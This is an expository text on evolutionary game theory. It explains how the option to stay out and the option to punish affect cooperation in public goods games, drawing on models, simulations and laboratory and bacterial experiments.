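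The endless, regular cycle depends on how people copy one another. If people occasionally switch to whichever strategy is best at the time, the oscillations die down and the population settles at the resting point. In a simulation of 5,000 people who copied anyone who had earned even slightly more, the oscillations continued steadily. According to Hauert, the swings can also grow under some rules until only one strategy is left. Where the population settles with all three strategies present, all three must earn the same, or people would still be switching. Income at the resting point is therefore also σ.

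### The cycle among students and bacteria

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the predictions with 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer selected six members of a group. Each could take €1.25 or join a game, and those who joined could then contribute €1.25 or nothing. They did not know how many others had joined. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided the total among the participants. In the terms used here, N = 6, r = 3.6 and σ equals the cost of a contribution. The students were anonymous, but after each round everyone saw the decisions and what they had earned.

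In the first seven rounds, the students saw invented decisions that made one strategy look most common. That strategy was defection in six groups, cooperation in eight and non-participation in six. In round eight, as predicted, the students mostly stayed out after seeing many defectors, contributed after seeing many non-participants and defected after seeing many cooperators. During the remaining 50 rounds, which the experimenters did not manipulate, the most common strategy changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one.

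| | Predicted by the model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices to stay out | 42% | 33% |
| Participants who contributed | 38% | 43% |
| Cooperators' average earnings | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Defectors' average earnings | €1.25 | €1.46 |

Contributions did not die out, and still made up 29 per cent of all choices in the last 15 rounds. Defectors earned significantly more than the model predicted. Cooperators earned slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance. Overall the students averaged about €1.35, or 8 per cent more than they would have earned by always staying out, which is close to the model's prediction of no real gain.

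The experiment is better evidence for the model's incentives than for its assumption that players copy one another. Students who saw mostly defectors on the screen could work out for themselves that they should stay out. The experiment also had no compulsory version for comparison, so the claim that exit kept contributions up relies on other experiments, in which contributions to compulsory games declined.

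In *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity*, Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016) found the same cycle in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which can't reason about what to do. The cooperators release pyoverdine, a molecule that makes scarce iron available to any neighbouring cell with the right receptor. The defectors use it but don't produce it. A third strain serves as the non-participant. It makes a different pyoverdine that is only 74 per cent as efficient, but the defectors can't use it.

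Inglis and colleagues let the strains compete in pairs for 24 hours. The ratio of defectors to cooperators rose by a factor of 2.6, loners to defectors by 1.24, and cooperators to loners by 1.6. When they added enough iron to make pyoverdine unnecessary, the loners beat both other strains and the cycle disappeared. They then kept mixed communities for ten days, or about 50 generations, and found that loners stabilised the coexistence of cooperators and defectors.

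### Where exit alone does better

Changing whom people copy can make the cycle settle down. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, divided a population into two communities. People from both play together, but they copy only members of their own community. In simulations with N = 7, r = 4 and σ = 1, the outcome depended on how the communities differed at the start. In one run, the swings shrank and the shares of all strategies settled at fixed values. In another, which began with 80 per cent of one community defecting, the swings widened until each strategy in turn almost took over.

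The starting differences between the communities matter because they never fully disappear. Cooperators earn the same in both communities, and so do defectors, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes at the same proportional rate in each. If one community starts with four times as many cooperators per defector as the other, it continues to have four times as many. In the simulations, the population settled down when one community had both more cooperators per defector and more defectors per non-participant than the other. Bousseyroux and colleagues summarise this condition as neither community being dominated by a single strategy.

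But the overall share of each strategy at equilibrium is the same as in an undivided population, and everyone still earns σ. Copying within communities can therefore make cooperation steadier without making it more common or more profitable.

In *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, Beraldo and Sugden (2015) describe a game in which people do earn more than by staying out. Two people can agree to hunt a deer together, but either can cheat by going after smaller prey that the other's hunting drives out of hiding. Staying out pays 0. Someone who cheats a cooperator gains a, and the cooperator loses b. If both cheat, each loses d, which is less than b. If both cooperate, each receives a benefit x, which varies from person to person and from one occasion to the next. Each player knows only their own x. Sometimes x is greater than a, so a player does better by cooperating with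 a cooperator than by cheating one.

The possibility of staying out limits cheating. When some people stay out and others cheat, cheating must have an average payoff of 0, the same as staying out, or people would switch from one to the other. Cheats then gain as much from cooperators as they lose to one another, which fixes the ratio of cooperators to cheats at d to a. At that ratio, cooperating is worthwhile only for people whose benefit x is greater than ab/d. If nobody's benefit can be that large, cooperation cannot coexist with staying out.

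Beraldo and Sugden's simulations used a = 3, b = 4 and benefits (x) spread evenly between 0 and 9. With d = 2.35, people cooperate when x is above 5.1. At the resting point, 43 per cent cooperate, 55 per cent cheat and fewer than 2 per cent stay out. Cheats and those who stay out average 0, but cooperators average 0.84 because most of them have benefits well above 5.1. The average over everyone is 0.36. Hardly anyone uses the exit, but without it the cooperators with the lowest benefits would always do better by cheating, so cooperation would shrink until everyone cheated and lost 2.35.

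In the public goods game, all cooperators have the same expected payoff, and whenever that payoff exceeds σ, others join until the advantage is gone. In the hunting game, people with a low x have no reason to imitate those with a high x, so the high earners keep their advantage. Beraldo and Sugden note that their mechanism works for activities that always involve two people, such as most trade, whereas the cycle requires groups that can shrink.

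The result requires cooperation to sometimes earn a higher payoff than cheating, which makes the dilemma milder than in the public goods game. It also requires a stable mixture of all three strategies, which in the simulated example occurs only if d lies between about 2.31 and 2.4. For values between 1.33 and 2.31 such a mixture exists, but a population near it moves away and ends up with nobody taking part. Above 2.4 there is a stable state in which everyone takes part and some still cheat.

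Exit can also be useful for a time and then disappear. In *The Increased Risk of Joint Venture Promotes Social Cooperation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2013), the enterprise can fail, and the contributions are then lost. It is more likely to succeed when a larger share of participants contribute, so a defector lowers the chance that there will be anything to share. In a compulsory game with a high enough multiplier, this effect can sustain contributions once they are common, but it doesn't get a population of defectors to start contributing.

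Non-participants can free a population stuck in defection by replacing the defectors, after which small groups of cooperators can succeed and spread. When the multiplier is high, participants usually end up earning more than the non-participants' payoff, σ, and the non-participants die out. Cooperators then either take over completely or live alongside a minority of defectors, who survive if the enterprise is already so likely to succeed that one more contribution makes little difference. When the multiplier is low, the non-participants usually replace everyone else and the enterprise does not restart.

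## Neither freedom, one or both in the same population

Punishers can protect cooperation but practically never establish it among defectors, while exit repeatedly restores cooperation but can't make it last. When people have both freedoms, exit removes the defectors and punishers then keep them out. In the running example, with 100 people and rare exploration, the population consists of contributors practically none of the time if people can only punish, 39 per cent of the time if they can only stay out, and 86 per cent of the time if they can do both. Theorists needed three attempts to reach this comparison. In an infinite population, punishment alone can do better than exit alone.

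### Fowler's argument

The idea that exit helps punishment get started comes from *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (Fowler, 2005). In the model, everyone who takes part plays one large game instead of separate games in small groups. Each participant receives b times the share of participants who contribute, and each contributor gives up c. Punishment reduces a defector's payoff by p times the share of punishers in the population, and a punisher's payoff by k times the share of defectors. Punishers also impose a small fine on cooperators.

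Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1. In a population of defectors everyone earns 0, so people who stay out and earn 1 spread. Once nobody takes part, a single punisher can enter. The punisher is the only participant, so all participants contribute and there is nobody to fine. The punisher earns 3 − 1 = 2, so the others begin to copy the punisher.

Punishers then remain common. A rare defector saves 1 but loses p, which Fowler assumes to be larger than c. With p = 2 and k = 1, punishers can withstand any influx of defectors that makes up less than a third of the population. Rare cooperators lose more from being fined than punishers lose from fining them, however small the fine. Fowler proved that only a population of punishers is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small number of people with any of the other strategies cannot spread in it.

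Fowler also used the model to limit Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can sustain "anything else" besides cooperation. If people can leave, punishers persist only when members of a punishing population earn more than those who stay out, so b − c must exceed σ. A group that fined people for not wearing a hat could sustain the rule in a compulsory game even if hats were very expensive, but in a voluntary game people would leave once the hats cost them more than they gained from belonging to the group. This argument doesn't depend on the details of Fowler's payoffs, but it assumes that punishers don't punish non-participants.

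### Two corrections and two outcomes

*Punishing and abstaining for public goods* (Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund, 2006) replaced Fowler's payoffs with those of the model used here, in which small random groups are invited to play. An earlier version with the same title (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) explains the change by two features of Fowler's model that help punishers. A lone contributor earns as much as if the whole population were cooperating, which lets a single punisher prosper among non-participants. Punishers also fine cooperators for failing to punish even when there are no defectors to punish, which prevents cooperators from replacing punishers by neutral drift.

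Brandt and Sigmund also defend the small groups on historical grounds. For most of human evolution, populations numbered in the tens of thousands or more, but without modern institutions, hardly more than a few dozen or a few hundred people would have faced the same joint enterprise.

With the corrected payoffs, rare punishers cannot spread in an infinite population. At the resting point of the exit cycle, where 27 per cent of people defect, a punisher loses 0.3 × 4 × 0.27 = 0.32 per game by fining defectors. The punisher therefore earns 0.68, while everyone else earns 1.

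If punishers are common enough at the start, they eliminate the defectors, and the population settles into a mixture of punishers and cooperators who all earn r − 1, or 2 in the example. Otherwise the punishers die out, and the other three strategies cycle endlessly, with an average income of σ, or 1.

Brandt and Sigmund could not calculate exactly which starting mixtures lead to which outcome, but their simulations suggested that the share ending in the cycle roughly equals the punisher threshold. In the running example the threshold is 31 per cent, so about three in ten starting mixtures would end in the cycle and seven in ten in lasting cooperation.

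This only partly answers Fowler's question. When there are too few punishers, exit raises the population's average payoff to σ, compared with zero in a population of defectors. But it doesn't explain how the first large group of punishers arises.

The equations do contain a hint of how punishers might manage without one. On a very wide orbit of the cycle, almost everyone stays out almost all the time, so punishers meet hardly any defectors and their disadvantage shrinks towards zero. It never reaches zero in an infinite population, because a few defectors always remain, but in a finite population the last defector can disappear.

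### A chain of takeovers

In 2007, Hauert and colleagues therefore worked out the case of a population of 100 people in which exploration is rare. The population's history is then a sequence of takeovers by lone newcomers. Only six kinds of takeover happen often enough to matter.

| Current population | Newcomer | Chance of taking over | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 0.08 | The defector earns 2.4 and the others about 2 |
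| Defectors | Non-participant | 0.25 | The non-participant earns 1 and the others 0 |
| Non-participants | Cooperator | 0.07 | Two volunteers who meet earn 2 each, and the others 1 |
| Non-participants | Punisher | 0.07 | The same, since there is nobody to fine |
| Cooperators | Punisher | 0.01 | Both earn the same |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 0.01 | Both earn the same |

Neither freedom alone produces the fourth row. A lone punisher is about 70,000 times as likely to take over from non-participants as from defectors. Among non-participants, the punisher gains nothing until a second contributor appears. The two then sometimes end up in the same group, where they earn 2 each and others start to imitate them.

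Exit helps bring this about because non-participants have already replaced the defectors, so punishers never have to. In the paper's online tutorial, Hauert calls the state in which nobody takes part an "evolutionary junction". From there the population either goes through another round of cooperation, defection and withdrawal or switches to punishment.

The takeover probabilities are enough to calculate how much time the population spends in each state. Let T_C, T_D, T_N and T_P be the shares of time during which everyone is a cooperator, a defector, a non-participant or a punisher. In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For defectors, non-participants and punishers, with entries on the left and departures on the right, this gives

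0.08 T_C = 0.25 T_D

0.25 T_D = (0.07 + 0.07) T_N

0.07 T_N + 0.01 T_C = 0.01 T_P

The equation for cooperators follows from these three. The first equation gives T_D = 0.32 T_C. Inserting this into the second gives T_N = 0.57 T_C, and the third then gives T_P = 5 T_C. The four shares must add to 1, so 6.89 T_C = 1. This gives 73 per cent punishers, 14.5 per cent cooperators, 8 per cent non-participants and 5 per cent defectors. Hauert and colleagues report 72, 14, 9 and 5 per cent, respectively. The small differences come from rounding the probabilities.

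Without punishers, the last equation disappears and only cooperators can replace non-participants, so 0.25 T_D = 0.07 T_N. This gives 41 per cent cooperators, 13 per cent defectors and 46 per cent non-participants, compared with published figures of 39, 13 and 48.

In the compulsory game, newcomers almost never replace defectors, so contributors dominate the population less than a thousandth of the time, with or without punishment.

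### Why punishers end up with most of the time

When people have both freedoms, cooperators and punishers are equally likely to take over whenever a population of non-participants ends, but they differ in how long they last.

If every explorer is equally likely to try any of the three other strategies, a population of cooperators lasts for 33 explorers on average. A third of the explorers are defectors, each with an 8 per cent chance of success, and another third are punishers, each with a 1 per cent chance. A population of punishers lasts for 300, because the only explorers with a realistic chance are cooperators, and they can succeed only by drift. Defectors last for 12 explorers and non-participants for 21.

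Punishers lose their dominance as they do in the compulsory game: cooperators replace them by drift, and defectors usually follow. When people can stay out, however, they abandon defection after 12 explorers on average. After another 21, somebody restarts the enterprise, with an even chance of being a punisher. In the compulsory game, defection persists until several hundred thousand explorers have appeared.

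Exit therefore shortens the collapse that second-order free-riding causes, but doesn't stop the free-riding itself. The simulations by Hauert and colleagues follow this pattern at an exploration rate of one in 1,000. After early swings between the other three strategies, punishers usually dominate. Now and then cooperators undermine them, the swings return, and punishers re-establish themselves. In the compulsory game, defectors take over in the long run even when everyone begins as a punisher.

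Punishers hold the population for 72 per cent of the time when there is a direct route from non-participation to punishment. If they could enter only by drifting into a population of cooperators, the balance equations would give punishers and cooperators 29 per cent each. The non-participants who make the direct route possible hold the population for only 9 per cent of the time, but *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* points out that cooperation depends on their presence. An observer who looked at such a population at a random moment would probably see everyone contributing and nobody staying out, and could easily but wrongly conclude that the right to stay out was irrelevant.

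The result depends on chance, so it isn't simply a corrected version of Fowler's proof. Rare punishers decline in an infinite population with the same payoffs, but in a population of 100 the defectors can die out, which removes the punishers' disadvantage. A lone punisher can then survive by luck until a partner appears. Hauert and colleagues wrote in a 2006 draft that voluntary participation strengthens these effects of chance by making groups smaller when defectors are common. They found much the same shares with a larger fine and a larger cost of punishing.

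### What people earn

The shares of time also determine average payoffs, since each person earns 2 in a population of contributors, 1 among non-participants and 0 among defectors. With exit alone, the average is 2 × 0.39 + 1 × 0.48 = 1.26. With both freedoms, it is 2 × 0.86 + 1 × 0.09 = 1.81.

| | Cooperators | Punishers | Defectors | Non-participants | Average payoff | Average payoff by drift alone |
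|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither freedom | 0% | – | 100% | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| Punishment only | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0 | 1.33 |
| Exit only | 39% | – | 13% | 48% | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Both freedoms | 14% | 72% | 5% | 9% | 1.81 | 1.25 |

The comparison with drift matters most for the third row, exit alone, where contributors hold the population for 39 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the third they would get by drift. Most of the improvement is a fall in the defectors' share from a third to 13 per cent, but the non-participants' share rises from a third to 48 per cent, so exit alone mainly replaces failed cooperation with no cooperation.

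When individuals can both punish and leave, contributors dominate 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under drift alone, so having two contributing strategies and only one that defects does not explain the result. When individuals can punish but not leave, contributors would dominate two thirds of the time under drift alone, but they almost never do.

The average of 1.26 is consistent with the finding that the exit cycle's average payoff is exactly σ, or 1, because that finding holds only for an infinite population. In the finite population, cooperators earn 1 more than non-participants and defectors earn 1 less, so the average exceeds 1 whenever cooperators last longer than defectors. They last about three times as long because defectors succeed against cooperators in 8 per cent of attempts, while non-participants succeed against defectors in 25 per cent.

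Staying out would yield a payoff of 1, and permanent full cooperation would yield 2. Exit alone thus secures about a quarter of the possible gain from the joint enterprise, and the two freedoms together secure about four fifths. These figures leave out the losses from fining, which are close to zero when defectors hardly ever appear among punishers.

### When punishment alone does better than exit alone

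In the table, exit alone is clearly better than punishment alone. The order can reverse if enough people already punish.

In an infinite population without exploration that starts with 40 per cent punishers and 60 per cent defectors, punishers are above the 31 per cent threshold and earn 0.48 more than defectors. They spread until everyone punishes and earns 2. If punishers start at 30 per cent, they earn 0.04 less than defectors and die out, and everyone ends up with 0. A population with exit but no punishment earns 1 on average over the cycle, however many cooperators it starts with.

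| Infinite population, no exploration | Enough punishers at the start | Too few punishers at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 2 | 0 |
| Exit only | 1 | 1 |
| Both freedoms | 2 | 1 |

With exit alone there are no punishers, so earnings are the same in the first two columns of results. Exit adds nothing when punishers are numerous from the start, but when they are not, it keeps people from ending up with less than they could earn on their own.

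In a finite population, established punishers have only a temporary advantage, but it can last a long time. In the compulsory game with 100 people, a population of punishers gives way to defectors after an average of about 250 explorers. At an exploration rate of one in 1,000, each person has about 2,500 chances to reconsider their behaviour before then. Over any period people would plan for, a community that already punishes free-riders but has no exit could easily do better than one with exit but no punishment. The long-run shares don't show this because they also count the far longer period after the collapse.

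Hauert and colleagues expect widespread defection in enterprises that nobody can opt out of, such as preserving the climate. Their figures support this for a population that has to build up punishment from nothing, but it need not hold for one that begins above the threshold.

### People who could choose a group with sanctions

In the model, people end up under a regime of punishment because they copy successful neighbours. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) ran an experiment to test whether people would choose such a regime themselves. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment in detail.

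The 84 participants played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then played a public goods game with those who had made the same choice. Each person had 20 units to contribute or keep, and the multiplier was 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 units. Members of the sanctioning community saw what the others had contributed and could spend some of these new units on punishing or rewarding them. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 from its target, and each unit spent on a reward gave the recipient 1. After every round, participants saw what people in both communities had contributed and earned.

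A person earned 40 per round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished. In a community of 12, someone who kept all 20 units earned 17.3 more than by contributing them. The other 11 could easily share six units' worth of punishment, which took away 18.

In the first round only 37 per cent chose the community with sanctions. They contributed more on average than the others (12.7 units compared with 7.3) but earned less (38.1 compared with 44.4) because they punished heavily. Free-riders earned 49.7 in the community without sanctions and 30.2 in the one with them. Free-riding without sanctions increased in the second round, as it would if people copied the highest earner.

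These free-riders then earned less, because fewer and fewer of the people around them contributed. From the fifth round on, people who contributed at least 15 units under sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other community, and participants moved to the community with sanctions. By the last round 93 per cent had chosen sanctions, and they contributed 19.4 of their 20 units.

Hauert and colleagues see this experiment as support for their own result. They argue that people who freely accept the risk of punishment are unlikely to be defectors, so contributors risk less by joining them. The first round fits this explanation, since people who chose sanctions contributed more. But most of the later growth came from people who changed their behaviour when they moved. Among those who switched to the sanctioning community from one round to the next, 80 per cent raised their contribution,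 and 27 per cent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

The experiment tests the last step in the model, in which people leave an enterprise that defectors have ruined and join one where punishers protect contributions. The alternative to sanctions was another public goods game rather than a fixed income, but once contributions there had collapsed, people earned about 40 whatever they did, which resembles a fixed exit payoff.

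The experiment does not test whether exit revives cooperation by shrinking groups. With a multiplier of 1.6, a contributor gets back only 0.8 of each unit even in a pair, so contributing is a loss however small the group. It also does not test whether punishment can get started from a lone punisher, because some participants were already willing to punish when they arrived. In the first round, 13 per cent of all participants, or one or two in each group of 12, both contributed at least 15 units and punished people who contributed little.

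People departed from the model on second-order free-riding. Contributors who didn't punish earned more than those who did, so newcomers who copied the highest earners would have left punishing to others. Instead, 63 per cent of those who moved to the sanctioning community punished someone straight away. The share of high contributors who also punished stayed at about 40 per cent during the last 20 rounds. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7 per cent as much as those who did not, much as the model predicts for a population with few defectors left. Gürerk attributes the newcomers' behaviour to conformity, the same bias that Henrich and Boyd used to explain why a punishing majority lasts.

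Because the sanctioning community also allowed rewards, the experiment could not show whether punishment or rewards had attracted people. Gürerk separated the two in a further experiment. A community that could only punish did as well as one that could do both. In a community that could only reward, contributions began fairly high and then declined. In another version, Gürerk first showed participants the results of earlier groups. These participants were less reluctant to join the punishing community, reached full cooperation sooner and punished less on the way. This fits the model's assumption that people learn from the success of others, although here they learned from a written record before playing.

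*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 2006 experiment in seven European laboratories with 1,008 participants, using the original software and instructions. The table gives the results for the final round.

| | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions (of 20) | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without sanctions |
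|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Five laboratories met all the criteria Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Warsaw and Oxford, people with sanctions contributed far more than those without, but the difference in earnings could have been due to chance. Participants in Oxford gained only 1.3 units from living with sanctions, and more than a third still chose to live without sanctions in the last round.

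## How fines, costs, exit payoffs and population structure change the comparison

The running example uses 100 people, groups of five, a fine of 1 that lowers the punisher's own payoff by 0.3, an exit payoff of 1 and very rare exploration. Contributors dominate the population 86 per cent of the time when people can both punish and exit, 39 per cent when they can only exit, and practically never when they can only punish. Having both options still sustains the most cooperation under most changes to these values. But punishment alone can sustain more cooperation than exit alone if punishing lowers the punisher's payoff very little or if exploration is frequent. When groups compete, adding exit to punishment can reduce cooperation.

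### Population size

Punishers die out when cooperators replace them by drift. A single cooperator has a 1/M chance of doing this, so it happens less often in larger populations.

In a population of M people, a lone defector takes over from cooperators with probability 0.08. Non-participants then replace the defectors, and half the time a punisher takes over next. Cooperators therefore give way to punishers by this route at a rate of 0.04, while punishers give way to cooperators at a rate of 1/M. From the balance equations, punishers hold the population in the long run for 1 + 0.04M times as long as cooperators, which is 5 times as long among 100 people and 41 times as long among 1,000. The table holds every takeover probability fixed except 1/M.

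| Population size M | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 20% | 7% | 12% |
| 100 | 73% | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The last row is an approximation because a lone volunteer's chance of taking over from non-participants also changes with population size. In a larger population, two volunteers among non-participants are less likely to end up in the same group, so under the copying rule of the 2007 model this chance falls from 0.07 to about 0.02. Non-participants then last longer, and the punishers' share is about 93 per cent.

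Exit without punishment does worse in a larger population. With 1,000 people, contributors dominate only about 22 per cent of the time, and the average payoff falls from 1.26 to about 1.16, closer to the infinite-population value of 1. Punishment without exit becomes even less likely to succeed, since about 310 punishers, rather than 32, would have to accumulate by chance before they earned more than defectors. The advantage of combining exit and punishment therefore grows with population size. Hauert and colleagues regard 1,000 as a large population for most of prehistory.

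At a given exploration rate, though, punishers dominate for about the same length of time in large and small populations. A population of punishers survives about 3M explorers on average, but a population ten times as large also produces explorers ten times as fast. The interval of cooperation without punishment is shorter in the larger population, because the first successful defector appears sooner.

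### The size of the fine

In the voluntary game, the size of the fine hardly matters once it is large enough to deter defection. Fines affect payoffs only when punishers and defectors are present together, and neither normally replaces the other directly. Punishers replace non-participants and are later lost through drift, and there are no defectors to fine during either change.

Traulsen and colleagues derived an especially simple version of this result. They assumed that people always copy someone who earns more, never copy someone who earns less and toss a coin if the two earn the same. When exploration is rare, punishers then hold the population for a share of

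(M + 2) / (M + 8)

of the time, or 94 per cent for 100 people. The formula contains neither the fine nor its cost, and the multiplier, the group size and the exit payoff don't appear in it either. Under this rule only the order of the payoffs counts, so a defector who earns slightly less than the punishers fails just as surely as one who earns much less.

The same rule removes the small gain that exit produces without punishers. The population then spends half its time in non-participation and a quarter each in cooperation and defection, so the average payoff in the running example is exactly 1, the same as the payoff for staying out.

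When people sometimes copy lower earners, as in the 2007 model, weak fines do worse. Suppose the fine is 0.15 and costs the punisher 0.045, the same ratio as before. A lone defector among punishers still loses slightly more in fines (0.6) than it saves by not contributing (0.4), but defectors start to do better than punishers once they make up about a quarter of the population. They reach that share by chance often enough that their probability of taking over directly is about 0.013. The punishers' share falls from 72 to about 57 per cent, though punishers and other contributors together still make up about 75 per cent of the population. When the fine is below 0.1, punishers no longer deter anyone, and the population returns to the exit cycle.

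The standard fines are much larger than deterrence requires. A defector in a group with four punishers loses 4 in fines to save 0.4. In *Overpunishing is not necessary to fix cooperation in voluntary public goods games*, Dercole, Della Rossa and Papadopoulos (2013) replaced these accumulating fines with a fixed penalty per round, however many punishers there are, and let the punishers share the cost. They analysed the replicator equation for all four strategies and found qualitatively the same outcomes as with accumulating fines.

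A calculation for the compulsory game suggests why the change is so small. If each defector pays a single fine of 1 and the group's punishers split the cost of 0.3, the punisher threshold rises only from 31 to about 36 per cent. Defectors lose less when several punishers are present, but each punisher also pays less.

Punishers may also fail to act. In *Stochastic evolutionary voluntary public goods game with punishment* (2017), Quan, Liu and colleagues had each punisher impose fines only with some probability. They modelled 20 people in groups of four, who switched to strategies with higher payoffs at a rate proportional to the gain and occasionally switched at random. They then calculated which states the population remained in as random switches became rarer and rarer.

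With a fine of 1, a cost of 0.3 and a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the outcome depended on both the multiplier and the exit payoff:

- A large multiplier with an exit payoff that was not too small usually led to a mixture of cooperators and punishers.
- A large multiplier with a small exit payoff led to universal defection.
- With a small multiplier, people mostly stayed out, though a somewhat higher exit payoff gave contributors a small chance.

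The boundaries between these regions were irregular, so a slightly higher exit payoff did not always make cooperation more likely. The need for a large multiplier fits the deterrence condition. A defector who faces three punishers expects to lose only 0.3 and saves 1 − r/4 by not contributing, so the expected fine exceeds the saving only if r is greater than 2.8.

### The cost of punishing

The cost of imposing a fine has little effect when people can stay out of the game, but when they can't, it can determine whether punishment works. A lone punisher among defectors pays for four fines per game. If fines cost less, the punisher falls less far behind and needs fewer allies before punishing is profitable. The table shows results for the compulsory game with 100 people under the 2007 model's copying rule, with the fine kept at 1.

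| Cost of a fine γ | Lone punisher's chance of replacing defectors | Contributors' share of time | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about one in a million | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 29% | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 56% | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.026 | 76% | 1.5 |

With exit alone, the population contributes 39 per cent of the time and earns an average payoff of 1.26. When punishing costs 0.05, punishment alone produces more cooperation but a lower average payoff, because the population defects the rest of the time and earns nothing, whereas people who stay out earn 1. If punishing is free, punishment alone produces both more cooperation and a higher average payoff than exit alone.

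Even when punishing is free, punishment alone sustains cooperation less well than punishment combined with exit. With both, contributors hold the population about 89 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 86 per cent they reach when punishing costs 0.3. Exit already lets the population escape defection, so lowering the cost of punishment adds little. Combining the two therefore has a large advantage only when a lone punisher has to give up a good deal, for example because the people they fine might retaliate.

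### What staying out is worth

When exploration is rare, changing the exit payoff can have little effect. Hauert and colleagues report that their result is robust to changes in the exit payoff, σ, and in the multiplier. In the running example, the population consists of punishers about 70 per cent of the time whether the exit payoff is 0.5 or 1.5.

A higher exit payoff, σ, has two effects that largely cancel out. People abandon defection sooner because staying out is more attractive, but they are slower to resume the joint enterprise because they gain less from it. Whatever the value of σ, the return is as likely to start with a punisher as with a cooperator. The two effects stop balancing only when σ is near its limits. If σ is almost zero, people leave a population of defectors hardly faster than they would by drift, and if it is almost as high as the payoff from full cooperation, they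 have little reason to return.

The result also does not depend on contributing becoming profitable in small groups. García and Traulsen mention a version of the game in which each contribution goes only to the other participants. Contributors get nothing back from their own contribution, even in a pair, so defecting always gives a higher payoff within a group. But two contributors who meet still earn 2 each and can replace non-participants as before. Defectors replace cooperators more easily, because not contributing now saves them 1 instead of 0.4. This helps the punishers, because the population returns to non-participation more often and each return gives a punisher another chance. Their share in the running example rises from 72 to about 77 per cent.

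Reluctance to join can undo the result. *Via Freedom to Coercion* assumes that non-participants try each of the other strategies as readily as anyone else. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* examines what happens if they rarely experiment with joining, perhaps because the enterprise is risky. If they try joining only a tenth as often in the running example, non-participants hold the population about 47 per cent of the time instead of 9, and punishers hold it only 42 per cent. Punishers still last five times as long as cooperators, but it takes much longer for anyone to restart the enterprise. In a larger population, non-participation becomes the most common state only if people are even more reluctant to join, because punishers last longer relative to the other strategies.

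### Fining more people

Punishers could fine others as well as defectors. Fining cooperators who don't punish makes little difference, but fining people who stay out has a large effect and reduces cooperation.

Hauert and colleagues tested this by letting punishers fine non-participants as heavily as defectors, at the same cost to themselves. A lone punisher's chance of taking over a population of non-participants fell from 0.07 to 0.005, which is half its chance under neutral drift.

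The reason is the same one that keeps rare punishers from spreading among defectors. A lone punisher in a group with four non-participants loses 1.2 by fining them and ends up with −0.2, while most non-participants never meet the punisher and keep their income of 1. In the running example, punishers earn more than the people they fine only once they make up about 14 per cent of the population.

| | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants |
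|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers fine only defectors | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Punishers also fine non-participants | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

Contributors' combined share falls from 86 to 64 per cent. The average payoff, leaving out the fines themselves, falls from 1.81 to 1.56.

Hauert and colleagues note that fining non-participants makes punishment more stable once it is established. But established punishers hardly need protection from non-participants, who already earn only half as much. Punishers are replaced by cooperators, and the fines do nothing to prevent that. They do, however, stop punishers from becoming established in the first place.

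### When people experiment often

When exploration is rare, defectors dominate the compulsory game because punishers disappear before they are needed. Frequent exploration prevents this by constantly supplying new punishers, even though punishing lowers their payoff.

If people switch to a random one of three strategies at an exploration rate μ, each strategy keeps an average share of at least μ/3. In the running example, defectors earn less than cooperators once punishers make up 10 per cent of the population. When μ is 30 per cent, random switching alone keeps the average share of punishers at or above that level. Defecting then earns less than cooperating, even though most contributors may never punish anyone.

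Cooperators benefit most. Exploration also keeps supplying defectors, so punishers always have someone to fine and always earn less than cooperators. Traulsen and colleagues found that at high exploration rates cooperators become the most common type and punishers are barely more common than defectors. Hauert and colleagues had suggested in 2007 that the constant supply of defectors keeps punishers active and prevents cooperators from undermining them. The later calculations support this only in part, because punishment survives but cooperators still profit from leaving it to others.

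Under the strict copying rule used by Traulsen and colleagues, the resting point can be worked out for a large population in which half of all changes are random:

| Exploration rate 50% | Cooperators | Punishers | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither freedom | 29% | – | 71% | – |
| Punishment only | 58% | 24% | 18% | – |
| Both freedoms | 50% | 21% | 16% | 13% |

With exit alone, contributors cannot exceed 58 per cent at this exploration rate, because random switching keeps any single strategy from becoming more common than that. Punishment alone now does better, giving them 82 per cent, and adding exit to it hardly changes the mix among those who take part. Hauert and colleagues also found that, without punishers, defectors do worst at substantial exploration rates, while cooperators and non-participants do about equally well.

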